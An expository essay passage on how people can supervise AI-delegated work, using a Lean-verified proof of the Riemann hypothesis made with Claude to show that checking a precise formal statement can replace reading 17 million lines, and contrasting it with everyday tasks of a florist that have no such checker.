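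If the agent also writes the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. The florist should therefore at least read what the tests are meant to check, even if she can't read the code.

### A proof too long to read

The most complete replacement for reading so far comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes information about the prime numbers. It states that every point where the function equals zero has a real part of ½, except for those at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

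Mathematicians usually publish a proof as a paper that other experts read. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the claimed proof only as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At ten seconds per line, one person would need about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work, to read the 17 million lines of code. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

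The day after the release, the Lean community certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what this required:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis had to be correct.
- The code had to compile without errors.
- The theorem that the code proved had to match that statement exactly.
- The proof itself had to be valid.

Programs could do the compiling, matching and proof checking, but someone had to read the formal statement to confirm that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the rest support it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts the statements people need to read at just over twenty lines.

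A small mistake in those lines could have made the proof worthless. Suppose the statement had covered only zeros with a real part between 2 and 3. The zeta function has no zeros there, so any claim about all zeros in that range is true, including the claim that they have a real part of ½. Lean would accept a proof of this, but the proof would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis. A mistake that makes the statement false is less dangerous, because a sound checker won't accept a proof of it.

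Mathematicians could rely on the statement of the hypothesis for the zeta function because it was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it carefully. The release also proved a more general version for related functions. Those statements were new, so people had more reason to read them closely.

To supervise this proof, people mostly had to specify exactly what it was meant to establish, and nobody had to follow the 17 million lines. Writing that specification still takes expertise, though of a different kind from the skill needed to find the proof. This weakens the argument that people who lose practice at a task also lose the ability to supervise it. They may be able to supervise work they could never have done themselves if they can state the goal precisely and a reliable program can check the rest.

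### Why most work has no such checker

Most of what people delegate doesn't come with a checker like Lean, for several reasons:

- **The goal is hard to state exactly.** The florist wants an email that brings back old customers without upsetting anyone in mourning. She can recognize a bad email, but she can't write a rule that separates every good one from every bad one.
- **The answer depends on facts outside the text.** A program can confirm that a delivery plan adds up, but not that the van's payload figure is true or that a road is open. It needs a source, and the source can be wrong.
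- **The result comes later.** She may not know for months whether a new price was too low, and by then other things will have changed too.
- **A precise specification can cost more than the job.** Mathematicians had good reason to examine every symbol in the statement of a famous problem. Few people would do the same for a letter to a dealer.

Much work falls between a formal proof, which a program can check, and an email, which a person has to read. A florist can have a program check that each funeral delivery is within ten miles and scheduled to arrive before the service begins. She still has to read the message on the card herself, because only she knows that the customer asked her not to mention the illness.
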